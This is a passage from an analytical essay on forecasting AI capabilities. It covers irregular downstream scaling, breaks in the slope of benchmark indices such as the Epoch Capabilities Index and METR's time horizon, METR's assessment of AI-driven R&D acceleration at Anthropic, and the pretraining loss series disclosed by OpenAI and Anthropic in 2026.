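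For example, suppose three models of increasing size give the right answer probabilities of 2%, 4% and 12%, and give one wrong answer 1%, 6% and 8%. The rest of the probability goes to text that is not among the options. The smallest and largest models choose correctly and the middle one does not, although the right answer became more likely at each step. The loss on the right answer would fall smoothly and would not show the dip in accuracy. Schaeffer's team measured how the probabilities of right and wrong options change together as compute grows, and suggested that researchers may be able to fit scaling laws to the probabilities of wrong options too.

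If many questions on a test contain a similar trap, the whole score can fall and then recover, which researchers call U-shaped scaling. If only the fall is visible, they call it inverse scaling. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* notes that both patterns occur in practice. A forecaster who has only the falling part of a U-shaped curve would get even the direction of later progress wrong. The broken law can represent this reversal, but extrapolating it accurately probably requires results from near the turn, as in the addition experiment.

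Training methods can also hurt small models but help larger ones. In one set of experiments that Wei and colleagues describe, fine-tuning models to follow written instructions lowered scores on new tasks for models trained with 7×10^21 FLOP or less, and raised them at 10^23 FLOP. A developer who tried the method only on the smaller models would have rejected it. Another team soon got the method to work in smaller models of a different design, so the turning point is not fixed.

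### How many tasks follow a simple law

These examples do not show how common irregular scaling is. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked for a simple relation between loss and score on 46 tasks from an earlier study. They counted a task as predictable if plotting its score against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential, gave a nearly straight line. Eighteen tasks (39%) met this standard. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, rose abruptly, showed no trend or were too noisy to fit.

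The 39% is the share of good fits, and the share of successful forecasts could be higher or lower. A straight line that fits the available models may fail for larger ones. An abrupt rise is counted as irregular, but an S-shaped curve may predict the rest of it once it has begun.

The choice of validation text, on which researchers measure the loss, can even reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared better when loss was measured on computer code. On HellaSwag, the two sets of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared much better when it was measured on code. Changing the validation text changed the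 loss plotted on the horizontal axis but left each model's task scores the same.

The details of a test can also affect the measured trend. Two research groups trained models on some of the same text and tested them on ten of the same tasks, but they used different model designs, prompts and, in some cases, numbers of answer options. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction with scale in one group's results and followed a clean curve in the other's. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only one group found a trend, because the other's models covered too narrow a range of losses. An analyst who combined old and new results on such a task could easily mistake the effect of a changed test for a break in the scaling trend.

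### How far ahead the newer methods reach

Later work has improved predictions, but Lourie and colleagues conclude in their 2026 study of small-scale experiments that carefully chosen scores reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. They rely instead on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which extends Du's finding. Models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). A developer can therefore use loss to choose between two designs without predicting any task score. However, the result does not predict task scores at a loss that no model has yet reached.

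The neural network that Hu and colleagues built in 2026 does predict scores, and its average error was no higher on 13 tasks held out of training. It predicted which of two runs would finish with the better score on a task with 76.6% accuracy, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

About 90% of its advantage over those curves came from replacing them with a network that uses the run's earlier accuracy scores. Another 10% came from the losses on individual tokens, and the average loss added nothing useful. This suggests that the network is weak on the tasks where a warning matters most, since early scores contain little information while a model is still guessing. The results on MMLU do not settle the question, because there was little movement to predict. The network's error there was 2.0 points, but always predicting the average score of past runs gave an error of only 3.9.

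These tests extrapolate only a short way in compute. Hu and Liu's team predicted pass rates at about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, Snell's team predicted some jumps at four times the compute, and the 2026 network reached a factor of five within a single run. If frontier compute keeps growing 5× a year, a fourfold lead gives about ten months' warning. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores covered a thousandfold increase in compute, but only for problems that much smaller models sometimes solved.

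The three academic tests also used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the 39% comes from open research models. None of these studies shows what share of tasks is predictable for the frontier models of 2026. Averages over many tasks are steadier because different tasks improve at different scales, and capability indices make use of this.

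## Slope changes in public capability trends

Most claims that AI progress has sped up or slowed down are based on models' average scores across many tasks, which outsiders can compute for published models without training anything. Some researchers plot these averages against training compute, and others against release date.

### Scores against training compute

*How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) related benchmark scores to training compute across eleven language model families and five orders of magnitude of compute. Predictions for models with ten times the compute missed the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, by an average of 6 percentage points. Predictions for individual BIG-Bench tasks missed by an average of 18 percentage points. These were all backtests, because the larger models already existed.

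Fitting a trend across developers is harder than fitting one to a single company's runs, because two models with the same compute can differ widely if one developer had better data or methods. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) addressed this by first extracting a few underlying measures of ability from the standard benchmark scores of about 100 public models. Within each model family, ability rose with the logarithm of compute, but families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability. The paper then fitted S-shaped curves that predict the score on a harder task from these measures. Curves fitted only to weaker models could predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. The fitted curves were also preregistered so that they could be tested on later models.

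Both studies came out before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Fits on training compute can miss much of the gain from reasoning, as two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from its earlier model V3, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4.0×10^24 FLOP in total, only 18% more than V3. R1 scores 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), 6.6 points above V3's 133.1. Each year, frontier models without reasoning gained about 6 points and their training compute grew fivefold. Even if compute had produced that whole gain, 18% more compute would have added only 0.7 points.

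A curve fitted to compute before September 2024 would therefore have greatly underpredicted the performance of reasoning models. The second step of Ruan's method, which predicts performance on hard tasks from performance on easier ones, does not use compute and may have been more accurate. But this would require reasoning training to raise all scores together, and results on at least one benchmark suggest that it did not.

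### What a point on each scale means

Because compute explains so much less than it did, most recent work plots ability against release date. The ECI uses a statistical model from educational testing. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives its equation:

score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise with ability. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) converts α(C − D) into a score between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, and one two units above scores 88%. Epoch AI estimates abilities, difficulties and discriminations together, using about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. It can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

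The scale's zero and unit are conventions. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between two models released almost 14 months apart. Many scores are also imprecise. The 90% interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130, a width equal to more than a year of progress at the pace of that time.

METR's time horizon comes from nearly the same equation. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task, t, and fits

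chance of success = σ(α·(log h − log t))

The time horizon, h, is the task length at which a model's chance of success is 50%. Ability is now the logarithm of h, so the time horizon doubles with each fixed increase in ability. Lewis found that each 6-percentage-point increase in a model's raw score on METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling. The time horizon therefore grows exponentially when the raw score rises linearly.

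### The break in 2024

To look for a change in the slope against time, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new ECI record. It fitted a single line to their scores, then a hinge of two lines joined at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. A similar analysis of time horizons found a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in October 2024.

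The estimated speed-up is very uncertain because it rests on only 17 data points. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, 90% of the estimates fell between 1.3 and 3.1 times. The hinge fit scored better than the single line in 90% of the samples by one standard criterion that penalises extra constants, and in about 80% by a stricter one. This is good evidence that the pace increased, but it does not show that the change was abrupt, because Epoch AI had not yet compared the hinge with a smooth curve.

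The estimated date, April 2024, is before any reasoning model was on sale, and even its 90% range, from March 2023 to August 2024, ends before the first one came out. The likely reason for the early date is that a hinge fit has to join its two lines, so it cannot represent a jump. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning line is almost 5 points higher when the first reasoning models were released, and the two lines meet in February 2024 if extended backwards. A jump followed by a steeper slope can therefore lead a hinge fit to date the break several months too early.

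Those lines can also be used to estimate how soon an observer could have noticed the change. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 136.6, within the 90% range for the next non-reasoning record. In December, o1 scored 142.7, clearly above the range. An observer could then have known that something had changed, but not whether it was a single jump or a faster pace. If the old slope had resumed after the jump, the best model in April 2025 would have scored about 141. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, about 6 points higher, which is slightly more than the usual scatter around the line. Recognising the new slope therefore took at least seven months, and probably longer, because this calculation uses lines that Epoch AI fitted with later data.

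### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, tested whether the speed-up depended on the choice of curve or measure. Besides the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon, it used an index of mathematics benchmarks and one based on WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is time:

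| Curve | Equation | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + b·t | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant for each group |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with an estimated break | Constant on each side of the break |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + b·t + c·t² | Rises steadily |
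| Power law | y = a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(c·t) | Rises in proportion to the gain so far |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI scored the curves with expanding windows. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, measured the curve's error on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The first cutoff was June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for the time horizon. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves by their average error over the six months after each cutoff. The main conclusions held for four ways of preparing the data. Epoch AI also tested whether dropping an observation or a short stretch of data would change the ranking, to find out which curves came close to the best one.

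The reasoning split predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher than other models and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so the test could not determine the exact growth rate. The choice of curve matters far more beyond six months, because the reasoning split keeps a constant slope while the hyperbolic curve predicts infinite ability on a particular date.

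On WeirdML, a single line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have focused their reinforcement learning on mathematics and ordinary programming, where a computer can check the answers, rather than on this setting. But this is a weak test for acceleration, because only about a year of the WeirdML data predates reasoning models.

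Even on the other three measures, the study detects the break after it happened, since nobody could have drawn the reasoning line in advance. Only the windows that ended before September 2024 could show whether another curve predicted the break, but Epoch AI averaged them with later windows, whose data already included the break. The published ranking therefore does not show whether any accelerating curve predicted a faster pace from the early windows alone.

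The later update found no further change of slope in the public frontier. From September 2024 to June 2026, the records stayed close to a line rising by 14 points a year.

### METR's findings in November 2026

Growth in METR's time horizon has sped up by more than the 40% Epoch AI first estimated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. METR's 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months for models since 2019, so the new slope is nearly twice as steep on a logarithmic axis. METR has since added harder tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

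The same month, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

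Much of the public evidence is a trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Notes on an Anthropic model card, titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describe AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few tests link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI and ECI points are not directly comparable.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate of a 1.9-fold increase in slope since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The slope on METR's chart is about 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 before the change. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold increases. Including models from all developers gave a 1.4-fold increase. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less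 tuned to benchmarks than others.

The estimate also depends on whether the data contain a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart using only Anthropic's largest models of each period, first Opus and then Mythos. The data fitted quite well to a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If the faster slope began ten weeks after that model, when its help with research might have started to show, the ratio was 1.69. If there was a jump, some of what looks like a doubled slope is a one-time gain from moving to a new model line. Because the error bars are wide, dprkay also thinks the whole pattern could be noise.

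Outsiders cannot settle this with METR's other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the details could accelerate other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and disclose when they depended on redacted material. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public text identifies one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation for the speed-up only as a redacted "non-AI factor".

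An earlier episode shows how much a summary can leave out. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher value as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, but its uncertainty was too wide to distinguish that figure from the threshold of 2.

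### Who or what sped up Anthropic

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help from AI this would require. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to supply the entire increase. To double the combined growth of compute and compute efficiency, the growth rate of efficiency must rise by a factor of

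2 + (growth rate of compute)/(old growth rate of efficiency)

That factor is 3 if the two rates were equal and 2.5 if compute grew half as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally and the compute for experiments does not grow faster, research output rises with the square root of labour, so effective labour must increase by a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find.

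Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models. Cotra finds the agreement between this report and the calculation surprisingly good, but it is weak support because the calculation allows a wide range of answers and people cannot easily measure how much work they would have done without AI.

The rival explanation is that Anthropic had the same speed-up as OpenAI, about a year later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 break in the public frontier came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's did not start improving faster until late 2025. If AI had then doubled the pace again, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original pace. Instead, each company's pace appears to have doubled once. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning explains OpenAI's speed-up,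 and nostalgebraist sees no reason to attribute Anthropic's to a different cause.

The public ECI scores support the timing. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and over the next seven months its best score rose at a rate of only 9 points a year. The rival explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic did not begin large-scale reinforcement learning until later in 2025. Testing this would require knowing how much reinforcement learning went into each model, which Anthropic has not published.

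OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) cites OpenAI's own figures, which show that researchers' use of AI tokens rose by about 900% from July to November 2026. Lines of code per contributor followed a similar trend, but the number of experiments per researcher barely increased. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled progress at Anthropic, it should have had a large effect at OpenAI too, because OpenAI's models are not far behind. A shortage of chips could also limit the number of experiments, however useful the AI was.

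The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI is now the main cause, better models should speed up research further, so Anthropic's slope should keep rising and other companies' slopes should follow. If the cause was a new training method, the slope should stay at its new level, or fall once developers cannot expand that training as quickly. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic gave an unreleased model an AECI of 186.3 in December 2026. Another commenter there calculated that this score, the newest available, was on trend, so it does not show a further rise in slope, but a single score is little evidence either way. The best public model scored 179.4, which is about three months behind at the recent pace, so Anthropic can see changes in slope before the public can.

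The public frontier could steepen soon even if no company changes its pace. The frontier is the highest score at each date, so it steepens when a company whose scores are rising faster overtakes the leader. Todd describes a similar effect in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue has grown at an increasing rate as Anthropic's share has risen.

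Anthropic took the ECI lead in June 2026. At 22 points a year, its score would reach about 175 by January 2027, compared with 170 on Epoch AI's straight-line forecast. This slope forecast has a cause that anyone can measure beforehand. It would be hard to confirm quickly, though, because 175 is within Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record at that date (166 to 176).

### Whether the scale itself bends

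All these slopes depend on the assumption that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which Lewis argues the data don't guarantee. In the ECI equation, the S-shaped function σ determines how much ability separates a score of 27% from one of 50%, and other functions fit the scores about as well. Replacing σ would change the details more than the overall trend. The equation also uses the same shape for every benchmark, which is a more serious problem because the benchmarks have changed over time.

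Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that their discrimination is about 1.5 times that of older benchmarks, or about twice without an adjustment that pulls the estimates together. If the new tests favour the skills that reasoning models are good at, the index could rise faster without any general speed-up.

The time horizon may have a similar fault. METR's shortest tasks, about a quarter of the total, are single steps in software work, while most of the others are longer projects. Scores on the projects rise more sharply because, as in exact-match scoring, every step has to be right. Progress on METR's tasks sped up at about the time models had mastered the short ones. Lewis concludes that the ECI and the time horizon may share a distortion, which would make their agreement about 2024 much weaker evidence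 than it appears. WeirdML, a single benchmark with lower discrimination, showed no speed-up. That result is consistent with this account, but it fits equally well with Epoch AI's explanation that developers did not train for WeirdML.

The objection is plausible given the public scores. Record-setting models without reasoning scored between 126 and 138, and record-setting reasoning models between 137 and 162. The two groups barely overlap, so the steeper slope comes almost entirely from a part of the scale that models without reasoning never reached. If each point above 137 represented a little less than half as much progress as a point below it, the change in slope would disappear. The jump would remain, because stretching the scale cannot change the order of the scores, and o1 scored higher than every non-reasoning record-setter, including GPT-4.5, which came out two months later.

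The same reasoning can be used to check the second speed-up. OpenAI went from 147.1 with o3 to 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in 372 days, while Anthropic went from 146.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in 253 days. Both companies crossed the same part of the scale, so uneven spacing between points on the scale cannot explain why Anthropic crossed it faster. The comparison supports the claim that Anthropic's pace rose relative to OpenAI's, but it does not show why. The scores also have margins of about 1.5 to 3 points, and following a leader may be easier than leading.

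Distortion can also hide a break. Benchmark developers respond to the latest models, and dprkay suggests that this might make index trends look straighter than the underlying progress. Pretraining loss avoids that problem because it doesn't require anyone to keep designing harder questions. OpenAI published its own loss series in November 2026, and Anthropic published one in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A form of Lewis's objection still applies to loss, because prediction error has a fixed unit but equal reductions in error need not be equal gains in ability.

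## Pretraining loss disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic

Frontier developers rarely publish their pretraining losses. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released a series going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). The aim was to give developers a shared measure on which to base safety limits. Anthropic published its own curve 12 days later. With both series, outsiders can begin to check whether loss at the frontier changes slope before benchmark scores do.

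### OpenAI's 13 models

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. Code is easier to predict than ordinary text, so the losses are far lower than those in the earlier examples. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), from overfeed.news, reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

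In its reply, Anthropic compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. The table combines the early values with those from the reply, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary.

| Model | Release | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
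| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed for almost three years. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, still had a loss close to GPT-4's. Until then, only GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a clearly lower loss. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, GPT-6.2 Astra's was far lower, and an unreleased internal model's was lower still.

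### A hinge with few points after it

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) published METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, two days after the release. They fitted a hinge to loss against release date. The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They plotted the internal model but left it out of the fit.

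The slope after the break is estimated from at most six models, because at least seven of the 13 (the six in the table and GPT-5.2) came out before it. These later models also provide most of the information about when the break happened. The fall is large, about 0.12 nats in nine months on the fitted line, so some change almost certainly happened, but its exact slope and date are much less certain. The change could also include a jump in level that the hinge doesn't show, as with the 2024 break in benchmark scores.

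The factor of seven is a poor measure of how unusual 2026 was, because the fitted average of 0.022 nats a year combines a fast fall and a nearly flat period. Most of the earlier fall came in one step of 0.08 nats between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most 15 months apart. The loss was then falling by at least 0.065 nats a year, three times the fitted average. Over the next two years, from GPT-4 to o3, it fell by only about 0.004 nats a year. The 2026 slope is roughly 40 times as steep as in those two years, but at most about 2.4 times as steep as between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

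Another difficulty is that the slope of loss against release date may partly reflect how often OpenAI replaced its base model. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, probably because they share a base model or use close variants of one. If so, the flat stretch contains many products but few attempts at a better base model. Similarly, the six releases after the break could come from only two or three large training runs.

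The internal model would be a good held-out test of the later line, since METR did not use it in the fit. Its lower loss shows that loss continued to fall after GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI's chart dates an unreleased model by when the company evaluated it. This date is earlier than a release date would be, so the recent fall looks faster.

### Two years of work arriving at once

Under an ordinary scaling law, steady growth in compute reduces the excess loss by the same fraction each year, so the yearly drop gets smaller. The steeper drop in 2026 must therefore come from faster growth in compute or compute efficiency, a larger reduction in loss from the same proportional increase in compute, or a problem with the measurement.

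gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that delayed work arrived all at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research progress coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the results of two years of ordinary human research, and trained a few successively larger models with computing power it already had. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large run, which outsiders usually put at three to four months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

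A rough calculation supports gw. Suppose the loss on OpenAI's code has a floor of 0.5, and the excess loss falls with the exponent of 0.15 from the earlier worked example. If OpenAI had increased its pretraining compute fivefold every year after GPT-4 without improving its methods, its loss would have reached about 0.67 by November 2026.

| Assumed floor | Loss in November 2026 with steady scaling from GPT-4 | Increase in compute needed to go from 0.90 to 0.76 |
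|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 6-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 18-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 66-fold |

Under all three assumptions, steady scaling would have taken OpenAI's loss below 0.76. Five-fold yearly growth since GPT-4 would have multiplied compute by about 370, far more than any of the increases in the last column. The floors and the exponent are guesses, but on these numbers the steep fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI's loss part of the way back to the old trend. The slope against time would then really have changed, without any change in the slope against scale.

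gw's explanation also implies a forecast. Once OpenAI has used up the backlog, the fall should slow. With a floor of 0.5, fivefold growth in compute would lower the loss from 0.76 by about 0.06 in the following year, a little over a third of the recent pace. Better methods would add to that.

### Compute, methods and AI researchers

More compute is part of gw's account and could be most of the explanation. Data centres with about a gigawatt of power, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, were due for completion in 2026. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but that finding came from Anthropic's internal data and does not apply to OpenAI.

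In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which is the data that would help most. If OpenAI had used more compute without better methods, the old and new models would lie on one curve. If it had found better methods, the new models would lie below the old curve, and the gap would widen as compute increased if those methods had also raised the return on compute.

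Better methods may have contributed, since Patel and Han found large efficiency gains in small training runs. Raschka expects further gains from unglamorous work, such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix.

Even with the right plot, it may be impossible to say how much of a gain came from compute and how much from methods. Some methods save little compute in small runs and much more in large ones, as in Davidson's example of mixture of experts. OpenAI could have invented such a method during the stall and seen little benefit until it trained a much larger model. An analyst could then credit most of the gain to the new methods, because the extra compute would have achieved much less with the old ones, or to the compute, because the new methods would have achieved much less without it.

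The most consequential explanation is that AI systems are speeding up pretraining research. METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's faster benchmark gains to AI, and Cotra, who also worked on the loss analysis, considers AI's help there dramatic. Don't Worry About the Vase describes OpenAI's loss data as further evidence that overall progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

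The timing makes AI a less likely cause of the first part of the fall. A model that came out in February or March 2026 after a three- to four-month training run must have started training by late 2025, and researchers must have chosen its methods even earlier. METR thought that AI mattered less to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 than it did a year later. At OpenAI, researchers' use of AI tokens rose about tenfold between July and November 2026. That was too late to cause a break in February, but it could have helped with the newest models.

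But the case against AI help is not conclusive. dprkay guesses that better methods take perhaps three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in later stages of training. If AI began to speed up research noticeably in autumn 2025, its effect on loss would then appear in the first half of 2026, when the loss began to fall.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. He would have less reason to place the burst in 2027 if AI had already produced one.

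gw's explanation is therefore the best default for the early part of the break. It relies on events that people had described before OpenAI published its data, and it needs no new mechanism. The cause of the later points is harder to identify. If AI help becomes the main cause, OpenAI should need less and less compute to reach a given loss, and loss should keep falling steeply after the backlog is gone.

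### Whether the measurement could have made the break

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph could be an artefact of how the company measured loss. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible, and reports two weaknesses in the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, perhaps without correcting for the change, and it acknowledges that its set of held-out code is small.

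Loss is averaged per token, so changing the tokeniser can change the loss even if the model predicts the code equally well. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4o's tokeniser splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens than GPT-4's. The same total error would be averaged over fewer tokens, which would raise the loss by about 5%. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be equivalent to 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, an improvement of 0.05 nats over GPT-4 despite the apparent plateau. An uncorrected change like this could make the early slope look too shallow and the contrast with 2026 too strong. It could not explain a fall that began almost two years later, unless OpenAI changed the tokeniser again.

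A small test set adds noise, but probably not enough to matter for the break. All the models are tested on the same code, so the effect of an unusually hard file largely cancels out in comparisons. If the difference in loss between two models had a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across tokens, 100,000 independent tokens would measure the average difference to within about 0.002 nats. Tokens in the same file are not independent, so the real error would be larger. It could easily exceed the 0.002 gap between GPT-4o and o3, but it is very unlikely to account for a fall of more than 0.1.

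Ord has also objected that OpenAI measured loss only on code. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so they could improve on this test much faster than at predicting text in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested whether the choice of text matters, using 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured their base models' losses on web text, code and miscellaneous text, corrected for differences between tokenisers, and used only text newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and the relation between loss and capability was about the same for each.

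This weakens Ord's objection but does not remove it. Each of Ivanov's three categories combined three datasets, and the individual datasets agreed less closely. OpenAI's test comes from a single company's codebase. A correlation across many developers' models also does not show whether one developer changed its training mix at the break. OpenAI could settle the question by running its 13 base models on fresh web text, without any new training.

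### Equal loss, unequal ability

In Anthropic's reply, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published Anthropic's loss curve next to OpenAI's. Both curves fall over time. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the levels are not comparable, and oaoage reports that only the slopes are. But if Anthropic's code is more predictable or its tokeniser makes longer tokens, the same improvement will produce a different fall in nats, and so a different slope. Comparing each company's ratio of later to earlier slope would avoid most of this problem.

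Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning, which can be substantial, as the earlier table shows. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal loss, yet GPT-4o scores 127 on AECI and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 137, so ranking the three models by loss would wrongly put GPT-4.5 first.

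Anthropic's models show the same thing. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. The first and last came out eight months apart, so AECI rose by about 15 points a year while loss barely changed. That is about the slope METR's analysis implies for Anthropic as a whole before October 2025, so improvements after pretraining were enough to keep the Sonnet models on the company's overall trend for those eight months.

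These are selected cases, and Ivanov's 19 models better show the usual pattern. Ivanov used a linear fit to predict each model's ECI score from its loss and release date, and estimated that scores at a fixed loss rise by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so about half of its progress came without any fall in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, the share was clearly much higher than half.

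### Which moved first

Even someone inside OpenAI would have seen no warning of the 2024 break in benchmark scores in the company's loss series. From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002 while AECI rose by 22 points. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and AECI rose by 10 points. At that rate, a fall of 0.002 would correspond to a gain of less than one point. Epoch AI names three changes from the same few months: more computation when models answer, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning. None of them affects how well a base model predicts held-out code.

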